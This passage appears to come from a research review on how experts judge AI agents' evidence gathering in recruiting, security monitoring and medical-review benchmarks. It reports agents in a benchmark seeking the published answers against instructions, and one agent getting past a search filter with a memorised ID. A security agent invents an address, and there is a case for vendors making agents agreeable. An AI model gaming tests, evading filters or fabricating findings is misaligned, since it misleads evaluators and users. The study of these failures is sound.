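| Interview score | +9.1 points | +4.4 points |
| Language test | +10.8 points | +13.6 points |
| Analytical test | +3.4 points | +3.1 points |

When Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the weight on the interview fell from 10.0 to 7.1 points. So recruiters gave an agent's interview between half and 70% of the weight they gave their own, and they relied more on the language test.

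Recruiters may have given the agent's interviews less weight because an AI conducted them, or because the recruiters hadn't taken part in them. The only human interviews they evaluated were ones they had conducted themselves, and they might have given a colleague's interview just as little weight. To find out, the firm would have had to ask some recruiters to judge interviews that other recruiters had conducted.

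The drop was concentrated among recruiters who considered interviews more important than tests. This supports the idea that they were deliberately weighing the evidence differently, but it doesn't show whether they doubted the agent's questions or felt less sure about a conversation they hadn't had. If the agent's interviews were more informative, recruiters should have given them more weight, unless a recruiter learns much less from a recording than from talking to someone.

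Recruiters also took longer to decide after an agent's interview. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after a human's interview. The recruiters may have been reviewing unfamiliar evidence more carefully, or interviews may have piled up outside their working hours, since the agent could work at any time.

### Recruiters who used the ratings without the transcripts

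The recruiters at PSG had evidence without a rating. Those studied in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) had both evidence and a rating, and mostly used the rating. The paper's two experiments took place at micro1, an online recruitment platform that two of the authors are affiliated with.

The platform's agent interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes about the skills a job requires, and sets a short coding task for technical roles. Its report rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. It also links to the video and full transcript, which recruiters typically didn't open.

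In the first experiment, all 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs had completed the interview. Recruiters saw each résumé and an automatic score for how well it matched the job, and some also saw the agent's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the report then interviewed the shortlisted candidates.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The platform invited 25,536 of them to the agent's interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group.

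| Experiment | Shortlisted candidates | Pass rate without the report | Gain with the report | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pool of candidates | 140 | 28.6% | 17.5 points | 8.5 | 1 to 34 |
| Whole hiring process | 70 | 34.3% | 20.0 points | 11.8 | −3 to 43 |

These figures count candidates who missed the final interview as failures. The gains are large but uncertain, and chance could plausibly explain the one in the second experiment. In that experiment, the recruiters with the report also chose from a larger group, which could account for up to 4.5 points of the gain, according to a simulation by Aka and colleagues. In the first experiment, different recruiters worked with and without the report, so some of the gain may reflect differences in their skill.

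The ratings changed whom recruiters chose. In the first experiment, 23% of the candidates shortlisted without the report had a rating of Mid-level or better on every skill. With the report, the figure was about 48%, and the shortlisted candidates had résumé scores about 5.6 points lower. Recruiters were willing to choose candidates with weaker résumés if their ratings were higher. The recruiters were not asked how reliable they thought the agent was or how well it had conducted the interview.

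To find out where the agent's report is most useful, Aka and colleagues analysed 4,372 past candidates who had completed both an agent's interview and a final human one. When comparing a junior candidate who passed the final interview with one who failed, a model based on conventional information ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time. Adding the agent's report raised this to 79%. For more senior roles, the figure rose from 78% to 86%. Junior candidates have short work histories, so the interview has more to add. Recruiters should therefore give the report more weight for junior candidates, but it is hard to judge how much more when everyone is rated on the same four-point scale.

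An outside developer also checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with the agent on 96.1% of 180 judgments about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. This is good evidence that the agent interpreted the answers correctly, but weaker evidence that it gathered information well, because the developer judged answers to questions the agent had chosen.

#### Candidates who never entered the record

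About 75% of the candidates the platform invited did not complete the agent's interview. Their résumé scores, education, experience and gender explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. After adjusting for those characteristics, a candidate's predicted chance of passing was not clearly related to dropping out, so there was little sign that candidates left because they would have failed.

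Candidates who complete the interview may be keener to find work than those who don't. Five months later, 22.4% of those who completed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who didn't. Even candidates who completed the interview and failed were more likely to have a new job than those who dropped out. So the whole process may have done better partly because it selected motivated people, not only because the agent found out more about them.

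Other interviews may put off stronger candidates. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied interviews in which applicants record their answers without meeting an interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues, the study found that requiring such an interview, with an AI assessing the answers, cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave. A recruiter could therefore have an accurate report on everyone who remained and still miss the best candidate.

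### Security analysts and an agent's findings, verdict and recommendation

At PSG the agent gave no rating, and at micro1 recruiters rarely looked at the evidence. Banstola and colleagues' study of a university's security operations centre, the team that watches its computers for intrusions, better shows how experts treat evidence and verdict when they examine both. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an agent to help with the centre's alerts. The study covers 108 alerts that six other analysts ran through the agent between late April and July 2026.

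An alert might report that a computer on campus has contacted a suspicious internet address. The agent looks up the address in databases of known threats and searches the university's logs for the device that contacted it. It then uses other university records to identify the device and its owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. The agent can't change anything in these systems. It drafts a report with its findings, a verdict and a recommended action, and the analyst decides what to file.

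#### Why screenshots mattered

The first version described its search results in text. The text was correct, but analysts were suspicious of it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. They couldn't tell from a sentence whether a database had flagged an address or the language model had made up the result.

The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The agent's model could produce only text, so it couldn't have faked the images. Analysts became much more willing to use the drafts, and the share of the centre's alerts they ran through the agent rose from 1.4% over the first four weeks to 47.9% over the last four.

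This is the closest any of these workplaces came to changing how experts saw an agent's information gathering while its searches stayed the same. But it wasn't a controlled test. Analysts had used the agent on only three alerts before the change, the researchers later improved the layout of its reports, and analysts began writing their own instructions for it. Convenience may also have mattered, because analysts always attached screenshots to their own reports, so a draft without screenshots left them more work.

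A screenshot shows that a lookup took place and what it returned, but not whether the agent made the right lookups or understood the results. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The agent looked up the malware and wrongly reported it as present on the computer in question.

In another case, the agent named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case.

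#### Three separate decisions

To measure how much of the agent's text analysts kept, the researchers compared the wording of each draft with the report that the analyst filed. The median similarity was 96.7%. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same devices and addresses. Analysts mostly either kept a draft nearly whole (at least 95% similarity in 59 cases) or rewrote much of it (below 75% in 28 cases). Vodrahalli and colleagues found a similar pattern among lay people, who first decided whether to use advice at all.

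Analysts sometimes kept the agent's text without accepting its judgment. They used at least part of the text in 98 of the 108 cases, agreed with the verdict in 72 and kept the recommendation in 74. An analyst can accept that a computer contacted a certain address but disagree that this was an attack. She can also agree that it was an attack but see no need to act, because the firewall has already blocked it.

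The gap between 98 and 72 comes partly from how the researchers counted, since keeping a few sentences was enough to count as using the text. But in the 34 cases where analysts removed the recommended action from the end, they still kept nearly all of the investigation. The median similarity in those cases was 94.2%, close to the 97.2% in the others.

The figures Banstola and colleagues report imply the following decisions. "Benign" is the high (favourable) rating, and "malicious" is the low one.

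| Agent's verdict | Cases | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts closed most of the uncertain cases as benign, often because they had information the agent lacked. Fifteen of those 26 cases involved the same kind of alert, about a service that lets people make a program on their own computer reachable from the internet. The alert looks suspicious by itself, but on a university network it usually comes from a student running a project. The agent couldn't get that context from any of its tools. Its uncertainty was reasonable given what it had found, and the analysts' additional knowledge gave them good reason to reach a firmer conclusion.

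Across the 108 cases, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports. They may have been right, but later readers of those reports won't know that the evidence alone was inconclusive.

No analyst overturned any of the agent's 38 benign verdicts. Most security alerts are false alarms, so all 38 may have been correct. But if the agent missed signs of an intrusion, that case is probably among them. The study can't show whether this happened, because nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. For the same reason, agreement on 72 verdicts doesn't show that all 72 were correct, especially since the analysts had read the agent's reasoning before deciding.

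The analysts relied on the agent more over time, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This reliance might reflect well-earned trust, or it might lead analysts to check the agent's work less, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did when they had a better AI. The centre's managers had allowed only experienced analysts to use the agent, so that users would be more likely to notice its mistakes. Analysts could also choose which alerts to give it, and may have picked those they expected it to handle well.

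### Evidence, rating or both?

| Study | Use of the agent's evidence | Use of its rating | What the study learned about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Recruiters used the interviews but gave them less weight than their own | The agent gave none | Most recruiters expected worse interviews |
| Aka and colleagues | Recruiters rarely opened the transcripts | Ratings changed whom they shortlisted | The study didn't measure it |
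| Banstola and colleagues | Analysts used at least part of the text in 91% of cases | Analysts agreed with 67% of verdicts | Suspicion eased after screenshots arrived |

The recruiters at micro1 accepted ratings without looking at the evidence, while the security analysts wouldn't accept even correct findings until they could check them. The recruiters didn't necessarily trust their agent more. They were generalists, and many of them probably couldn't have judged an answer about programming from a transcript. They also had up to 266 candidates each in the first experiment and thousands in the second, and a specialist would interview everyone they shortlisted. The security analysts knew how to investigate by hand and had to sign the final report, with no later interview to catch a mistake.

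Better outcomes also don't show that experts trusted an agent to the right degree. At PSG, hiring improved even though most recruiters expected the agent's interviews to be worse, and it might have improved further if they had given those interviews more weight. At the security centre, the drafts were popular, but nobody knows whether decisions became more accurate.

In the two workplaces where researchers could observe this, experts seldom looked for what the agent had left out. In the second micro1 experiment, recruiters could see the résumés of 19,133 applicants who hadn't completed the interview, but in practice they didn't consider them. The security analysts did better, filling a gap by hand in 12 cases after the agent's searches had returned nothing. But they told the agent it had missed a step in only four cases, and asked it to search more widely in only two. An empty result in a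 report is easier to notice than a search the agent never ran.

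## How do experts come to believe that an agent gathers information well or badly?

An expert seldom watches an agent search for information. She must judge how well it searched from its past results, how often it agrees with her, any mistakes she notices and the evidence in its report. None of these directly shows what the agent failed to look for. Nearly all the research on how people use these cues is about an AI's overall accuracy, and only one of the experiments described below, a quiz tournament, had participants experienced at the task.

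### Track record

The most direct way to judge a source is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) calls this outcome-based estimation. Its example is a pregnancy test, whose accuracy becomes clear with time.

People can judge an AI by watching it perform when the answers arrive quickly. In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), participants watched computer algorithms take a simple attention test. They soon learned how reliable each algorithm was and ignored what they had been told about its credibility.

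Experts can also learn to pick better agents. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed alongside 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team picked two agents as teammates, knowing only their nicknames. The teams could see which agents answered correctly, and they came to pick the better ones earlier. The rank correlation between an agent's popularity and the points it earned was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one. Each correlation is based on only eight agents, and the online one could be due to chance. When a team's two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

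The quiz players learned the right answer within minutes, but an investment analyst may wait years to learn whether the agent's assessment was right. She also rarely learns how rejected companies would have done, so she will discover more of the flaws that the agent missed than of those it invented.

Even a complete record of which of the agent's ratings were right would show only its overall accuracy. To judge how well the agent gathered evidence, the analyst would have to check its findings and look for any it missed.

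### Agreement with the expert's own view

When results come late or never, an expert can still compare the agent's ratings with her own opinion. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a company is a bad investment. She knows nothing about the agent, so she thinks it equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time).

A good agent would rate this company low 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless one would do so 50% of the time. After a low rating, the chance that the agent is good is therefore 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. A good agent would give a high rating only 26% of the time, so after a high rating the chance is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or 34%.

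| Agent's rating | Chance that the agent is good | Chance that the company is bad | Chance that the company is bad if the agent were known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Low | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| High | 34% | 63% | 31% |

In the last row, the analyst reasonably thinks less of the agent after it disagrees with her, though this can look like stubbornness. The agent's high rating could mean that the company is sound or that the agent is useless, and she should take both explanations seriously because she has good reason to think the company is bad. She also thinks better of the company, but by less than if she knew the agent was good.

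The 63% already allows for the possibility that the agent is useless. If she lowers her trust to 34% and then uses that figure to weigh the same rating, she will wrongly end at 70%, because she has counted one disagreement twice. The lower trust should affect only how she weighs the agent's next rating.

#### Where the idea comes from

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, analyse reports from witnesses who may or may not be reliable. In the model, as Merdes and colleagues set it out, a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one makes its claims at random. After a source makes a claim, the chance that it is reliable is

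h × r ÷ (h × r + a × (1 − r))

Here r is how likely the source seemed to be reliable before it made its claim, h is how likely the claim seemed at that point, and a is the chance that an unreliable source would have made the same claim. Trust rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller.

This rule has an awkward consequence for judging coverage, because an agent that searches badly finds little and so rates most companies high. Suppose the analyst thinks she is equally likely to have the thorough agent from earlier, which finds 90% of serious flaws, or the one with poor coverage, which finds 40%. Both raise false alarms on 5% of sound companies. If she is 80% sure that a company is sound and the agent rates it high, the chance that the agent is thorough falls slightly, from 50% to 47%. If the agent disagrees and reports a flaw, the chance rises to 65%. An analyst who is reassured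 whenever the agent agrees with her will trust it too much if most of her cases are sound. The security analysts who accepted all 38 of their agent's benign verdicts learned very little about its coverage from agreeing with it.

Bovens and Hartmann also show that several independent sources can make an unlikely claim more credible than a likely one. Suppose an agent reports that a particular supplier is suing the company. The analyst thought this had a 1 in 200 chance of being true, and an agent that invents lawsuits would name this supplier 1 time in 50. If she started with even odds that the agent was reliable, she should now put the chance that it is reliable at 20%. If another agent independently names the same supplier, that chance should rise to 91%, because two unreliable agents would rarely invent the same lawsuit. This only works if the agents are independent, since two agents that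 read the same mistaken blog post would also agree.

#### When agreement misleads

Judging an agent by how often it agrees with the expert is only as reliable as the expert's own judgment. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of her view in every case but is right only 60% of the time. A good agent, one that is right 90% of the time, will agree with her in about 58% of cases. She expects a good agent to agree 74% of the time and a useless one 50%, so 58% is closer to what she expects of a useless one. After 50 cases, 29 of them agreements, she will put the chance that the agent is good at about 9%. More cases would make her more certain that it is useless.

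Shared evidence causes the opposite mistake. If a useless agent bases its rating on the analyst's own memo, it will keep agreeing with her. After five agreements in a row, she will think it 88% likely to be good. She is again neglecting correlation, which here inflates her trust in the agent as well as her confidence about the company.

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows mathematically how a small bias can grow in this way. People in the model never learn the truth. They judge news sources by how well the reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Suppose a person's reasoning correlates with the truth at only 0.2. Even a perfect source would correlate with her reasoning at only 0.2, so she learns to treat weak agreement as a sign of accuracy. If a worthless source shares her bias and correlates with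 her reasoning at 0.1, she will conclude that it correlates with the truth at 0.5. If her reasoning correlated with the truth at 0.8 instead, she would conclude from the same 0.1 that the source was nearly worthless. People in the model can also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and seeing a wider range of sources doesn't necessarily help.

An expert has an advantage here because her own judgment should be stronger. But that judgment may be weakest in the unfamiliar cases where she most needs an agent.

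*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a rational reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality and thinks more highly of it when it reports what she expected. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, and everyone can end up worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what happened. A company that sells agents and measures their quality by customer satisfaction would have a similar incentive to make them agreeable, especially in fields where nobody checks the results.

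#### Whether people judge an AI this way

People judge a source by its claims, even when nobody asks them to. In Collins and colleagues (2018), *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, lay people who had read an unexpected claim then gave less credence to a different claim from the same source, by about 0.4 standard deviations. If experts do the same, a surprising item at the top of an agent's report may lead them to give less credence to everything below it.

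Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, compared how people judge human and computer forecasters. They scanned the brains of 25 volunteers who watched forecasters predict whether an invented asset would rise or fall. The volunteers bet on whether each forecaster would be right. Each forecaster appeared as either a person's face or a logo said to stand for an algorithm, but a computer generated all the predictions, so the human and computer forecasters differed only in their labels. Eller (2013), in *Assessing others*, a summary from the researchers' university, adds that the forecasters were right 30%, 40%, 60% or 70% of the time. The task didn't involve gathering information.

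The volunteers learned after each prediction whether it was correct, and each forecaster's accuracy was fixed, so the best strategy was to count a forecaster's successes and ignore whether they agreed with it. Agreement influenced them anyway. In the statistical model that best fitted their bets, they revised their opinion of a forecaster twice, once when they saw whether they agreed with its prediction and again when they learned the result.

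The label made a difference too. Volunteers gave people extra credit for correct predictions they had agreed with, but didn't do this for algorithms. They also judged algorithms more harshly for some wrong predictions, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its abstract refers to mistakes the volunteers would also have made, while part of its results section refers to mistakes they wouldn't have made. The study had 25 volunteers and the differences only just reached statistical significance, so this is modest evidence that agreement increases trust in an algorithm less than it increases trust in a person.

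*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) provides a stronger test for AI, though with lay online workers. In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. They started with 20 cases that most people felt sure about, and saw a model's prediction for each. The model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but was always right on 70%. Nobody learned how accurate the model was. Everyone then saw the same model predictions on ten harder cases.

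People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer in the harder cases more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also considered it more accurate and competent. The majority view was wrong on 6 of the 20 cases, so the model that always agreed with it made the same six mistakes, and participants trusted that model most because it shared their errors.

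In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people the model's accuracy on the 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. This overrode the effect of agreement, and people relied more on the more accurate model. But volunteers in Boorman's study still responded to agreement when they knew the results. Perhaps a single percentage is easier to use than a long run of successes and failures that people have to track on their own.

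A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced their reliance on the model only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If they had mostly been guessing when they agreed, confident disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know too little about a task may ignore a warning sign. They also caution that experts with more at stake may behave differently.

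Each team of expert quiz players wrote down its own answer before seeing those of its two agents. Gor and colleagues watched recordings to find out why teams revised their answers. The agents' agreement was the reason in 55% of decisions. When one agent backed a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems a little harsh. Two of the three opinions favoured one answer, and the team couldn't know that the majority was wrong in this case. Keeping that answer would be a mistake only if the team had reason to think that the dissenting agent was better, or that the team and the agreeing agent had reached their answer through the same misunderstanding.

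### Errors that experts see and errors that stay hidden

A visible mistake should lower an expert's trust a good deal. Suppose the analyst again gives even odds that an agent is good or useless, but now learns whether its rating was right. A correct rating raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%, so it takes about three correct ratings to make up for one mistake. But if she already knew that the agent was right 90% of the time, she would learn almost nothing from one mistake, because she should have expected one in every ten cases.

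People sometimes react to mistakes even when they know how accurate an algorithm is. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants judged from three grades whether a student had made the honours roll. The participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some were warned that people who tried to beat it did worse. Most departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more often when they received feedback. In the standard reference on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm's results avoided it even though it performed better than they did.

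Later work suggests that this aversion has limits. Liang, Sloane and colleagues gave psychology students an algorithm for sorting mammograms or judging which way dots were moving, and told them it was right 70% of the time. The cases were a mix of easy ones, which the students could mostly judge correctly themselves, and hard ones, on which they did little better than chance. The students ignored the algorithm on easy cases and used it on hard ones, which was the best strategy. They knew how often it made mistakes and had enough practice to compare its performance with their own. In the experiments where people avoided a better algorithm, the best strategy was to use it every time, so relying on their own judgment at all counted against them.

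Experts in the quiz tournament also reacted to visible mistakes. In one part of the game, an agent could answer without asking its human teammates unless they muted it, and a wrong answer could cost points. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Muting didn't affect the other part of the game, where agents made suggestions and the players made the final decision, so a team could distrust an agent's judgment about when to answer and still use its suggestions.

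Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them all active. Gor and colleagues estimate that 73% of the muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. Some delay was unavoidable, because they compared the teams with an ideal player who knew every future answer. The early decisions were further off, coming almost ten questions too soon on average. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it.

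#### When nobody reveals the mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's mistakes stay hidden. In the three experiments described here, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The researchers told the assistant to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

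Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Participants persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Participants persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
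| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When participants got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Trust started high, and feedback mostly reduced it. Even participants who had seen four mistakes often gave in to the assistant, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms that make mistakes.

Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with 420 students, this time choosing at random who received feedback. For the fifth question, they now used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% abandoned their correct answer when the assistant had previously been accurate, and 21% did when it had been inaccurate. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that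 could easily be due to chance.

The students noticed some of the mistakes. Among those who got no feedback in the second experiment, students with the inaccurate assistant reported more mistakes than those with the accurate one, but followed its advice just as much. Students could also recognise some false claims. In the first conversation, about a question they had felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure about, they could no longer tell false claims from true ones.

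Experts might do better than these students, partly because the experiment's design kept students from judging the assistant by how often it agreed with them. Whatever its accuracy, the assistant agreed with every student on exactly two of the first four questions, and the students had answered exactly two of the four correctly. In ordinary work, an expert who is right 90% of the time would notice that an agent that is always wrong agrees with her in only 10% of cases. But she would find it much harder to detect an agent that is wrong mainly where she has no knowledge of her own.

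The study examined the accuracy of answers from an AI assistant that was not searching for evidence. Its results still raise a concern about information gathering, because invented evidence is easier to notice than a search the agent never ran. Experts may therefore come to see an agent as prone to invention when its more serious fault is poor coverage, and so discount its low ratings too much and its high ratings too little.

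### Visible evidence

An agent can also show the expert the evidence for its rating, which she can check before any results are known. For instance, the security analysts described earlier became more willing to use an agent's findings once it attached screenshots of its searches.

Gor and colleagues studied which of the agents' explanations quiz players trusted. They measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length, how coherent its reasoning was and whether it quoted the question. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent's answer was right and whether players chose it.

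The features that best predicted players' choices mostly differed from those that best predicted whether an answer was right. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the agent had understood the question, which distinguished right from wrong answers 76% of the time, and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Players' choices were more closely related to quotations (70%) and to how similar the explanation's wording was to the question's (66% and 63% on two measures). Evidence grounding, meaning how far an explanation rested on specific clues in the question, was the only feature among the six best predictors of both.

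In one round, an agent agreed with the players' answer and was 95% confident, while another disagreed and was 80% confident. The players read both explanations and correctly sided with the second agent because it had cited the text of the question. Across the tournament, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues.

These are correlations, so grounded explanations may not have caused the trust. Agents may have given better explanations for easier questions, for example. Also, when players revised an answer, they mentioned an explanation as their reason only 4.4% of the time, far less often than they mentioned agreement between the agents.

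Explanations that contain nothing to check can do harm. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message naming the assistant's answer, while others had a conversation with it. On the fifth question, where the assistant was always wrong, 17% of the students who saw the message changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had the conversation. The conversation gave students more reasons to believe something false, and they often had no way to test those reasons.

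The quiz players could check a citation immediately because they had the question in front of them. The question also contained all the clues, so grounding showed that an agent had used the evidence it was given, but not that it could find evidence for itself. If an analyst opens ten citations in an agent's report and all of them support what it says, she can be fairly sure that the agent doesn't often misreport its sources, since an agent that got 30% of them wrong would pass this test less than 3% of the time. But an agent with poor coverage could pass it every time. To check coverage, she has to start with documents she already knows about and see whether the agent found them.

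## How closely do experts' beliefs match what agents actually do?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how accurately experts judge the quality of an agent's information gathering. Researchers have measured what agents find and asked people what they think of agents, but rarely for the same tasks. The closest evidence suggests that confidence in an agent's work is a poor guide to whether the work is sound. In one 2026 study, 11 of 20 professionals built models with the same basic flaw while using an agent, and none of the 11 noticed it.

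### What a test of calibration needs

Testing this requires measuring both how reliably the agent gathers evidence and how reliably the expert believes it does, on the same cases. Suppose an investment fund wants to test its analysts on 50 companies. Someone else would have to compile a nearly complete list of the relevant filings, lawsuits and news for each company, and record what share of it the agent found. The analysts would then read the agent's reports and estimate that share without seeing the list. If they estimate 80% on average and the agent found 60%, they trust it too much. If the averages match but their estimates are no higher for companies where the agent found more, the estimates won't help them decide which reports to check.

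Many studies don't measure what people believe about a system. Benk and Sokol describe the typical test as varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Other studies measure people's views of a system but not how reliable it is. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a trial of an AI system for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 participants would have accepted the system's summaries and reports without further checking. That may or may not be too many, depending on how good the summaries were, and no participant had completed a full review with the system.

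*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, and these estimates can be compared with the system's actual accuracy. It also notes that people who use a system for advice have to judge it case by case, while people who delegate to it have to decide whether to trust it as a whole. The recruiters who wrongly expected a voice agent to produce worse hires gave only an overall opinion of the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately as an open question.

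### Agents' conclusions compared with medical reviews

The most useful measure of evidence gathering comes from medicine. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, in which experts search for all the studies on a clinical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned these reviews into a test called SciConBench, which grew from 9,107 questions at the start of 2026 to 9,214 by October. For each question tested, an agent searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. Language models then split the conclusion into individual facts and compare them with the review.

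The reviews are online, so an agent can look up the answer instead of working it out. In a blog post, Jung says that agents went looking for the Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to. The researchers therefore built a "clean room", a search filter that removes Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by requesting a review from another database, using an identification number it had memorised. The researchers then closed that gap.

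| System | Could it find the published review? | Precision | Recall | Overall score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Yes | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| o3-deep-research | No | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a deduction for facts that contradict it. If the review supports 9 of an answer's 20 facts and contradicts 1, the answer's precision is 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43. Recall is the share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the agent's answer covers. F1 combines the two. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 answered a newer set of 185 questions, and the other systems answered a set of 268, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

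Every system that the researchers tested both with and without the clean room scored lower with it. A doctor would want an agent to find the published review, so the higher scores are the relevant ones for her. The clean-room scores are probably a better guide for questions about an obscure start-up or a particular family, because no expert panel has published a conclusion about them. An expert who forms her opinion of an agent on well-documented questions is likely to expect too much of it on questions that aren't.

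The scores also make the agents look worse than they are, because a true fact counts as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time. Contradictions are more worrying. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, contradicted the review in only 3% of its facts, but 51% of its answers contained at least one contradiction. If contradictions were spread randomly across facts, a doctor who checked five facts in an answer would have an 86% chance of finding none. She could come to think highly of the service even though about half of its answers contradict the review somewhere.

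SciConBench tests the whole task, so a low score doesn't show that the agent gathered its evidence badly. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as describing very uncertain evidence as proof that a treatment works. They found failures in retrieving or choosing sources in only 6. But their examples of these failures are of agents preferring older studies or using studies outside the question's scope. Studies that an agent never found are harder to spot in a log, and Jung and colleagues note that even the stronger models' coverage was incomplete.

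### Studies that chatbots miss

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* In July 2026, they put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search, 720 times in all. They then compared the studies each answer cited with those the Cochrane reviewers had included.

| Chatbot | Share of Cochrane's studies found | Share of cited studies that Cochrane included | Citations with wrong details |
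|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 52% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 69% | 0.2% |

Gemini's citations were the most relevant and the most accurate, so a reader who judged the chatbots by their citations would probably rank it first. But Gemini also missed the most studies, because it cited only about four per answer, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5. The short list wasn't exactly a mistake, since the chatbots were asked for individual studies rather than all of them. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the quality of the citations how many studies were missing.

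The chatbots were more likely to find large trials. Each doubling in a trial's number of participants raised by about 50% the odds that at least one answer cited it. An expert probably knows the large, prominent trials best, so if she tests an agent's coverage by looking for documents she already knows, the coverage will look better than it is.

Coverage also depended on things an expert might not think about. The chatbots found 43% of the studies on average when the user claimed to be a researcher, compared with 36% when the user claimed to be a patient. When Gemini was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers overlapped on only 56% of the included studies they cited.

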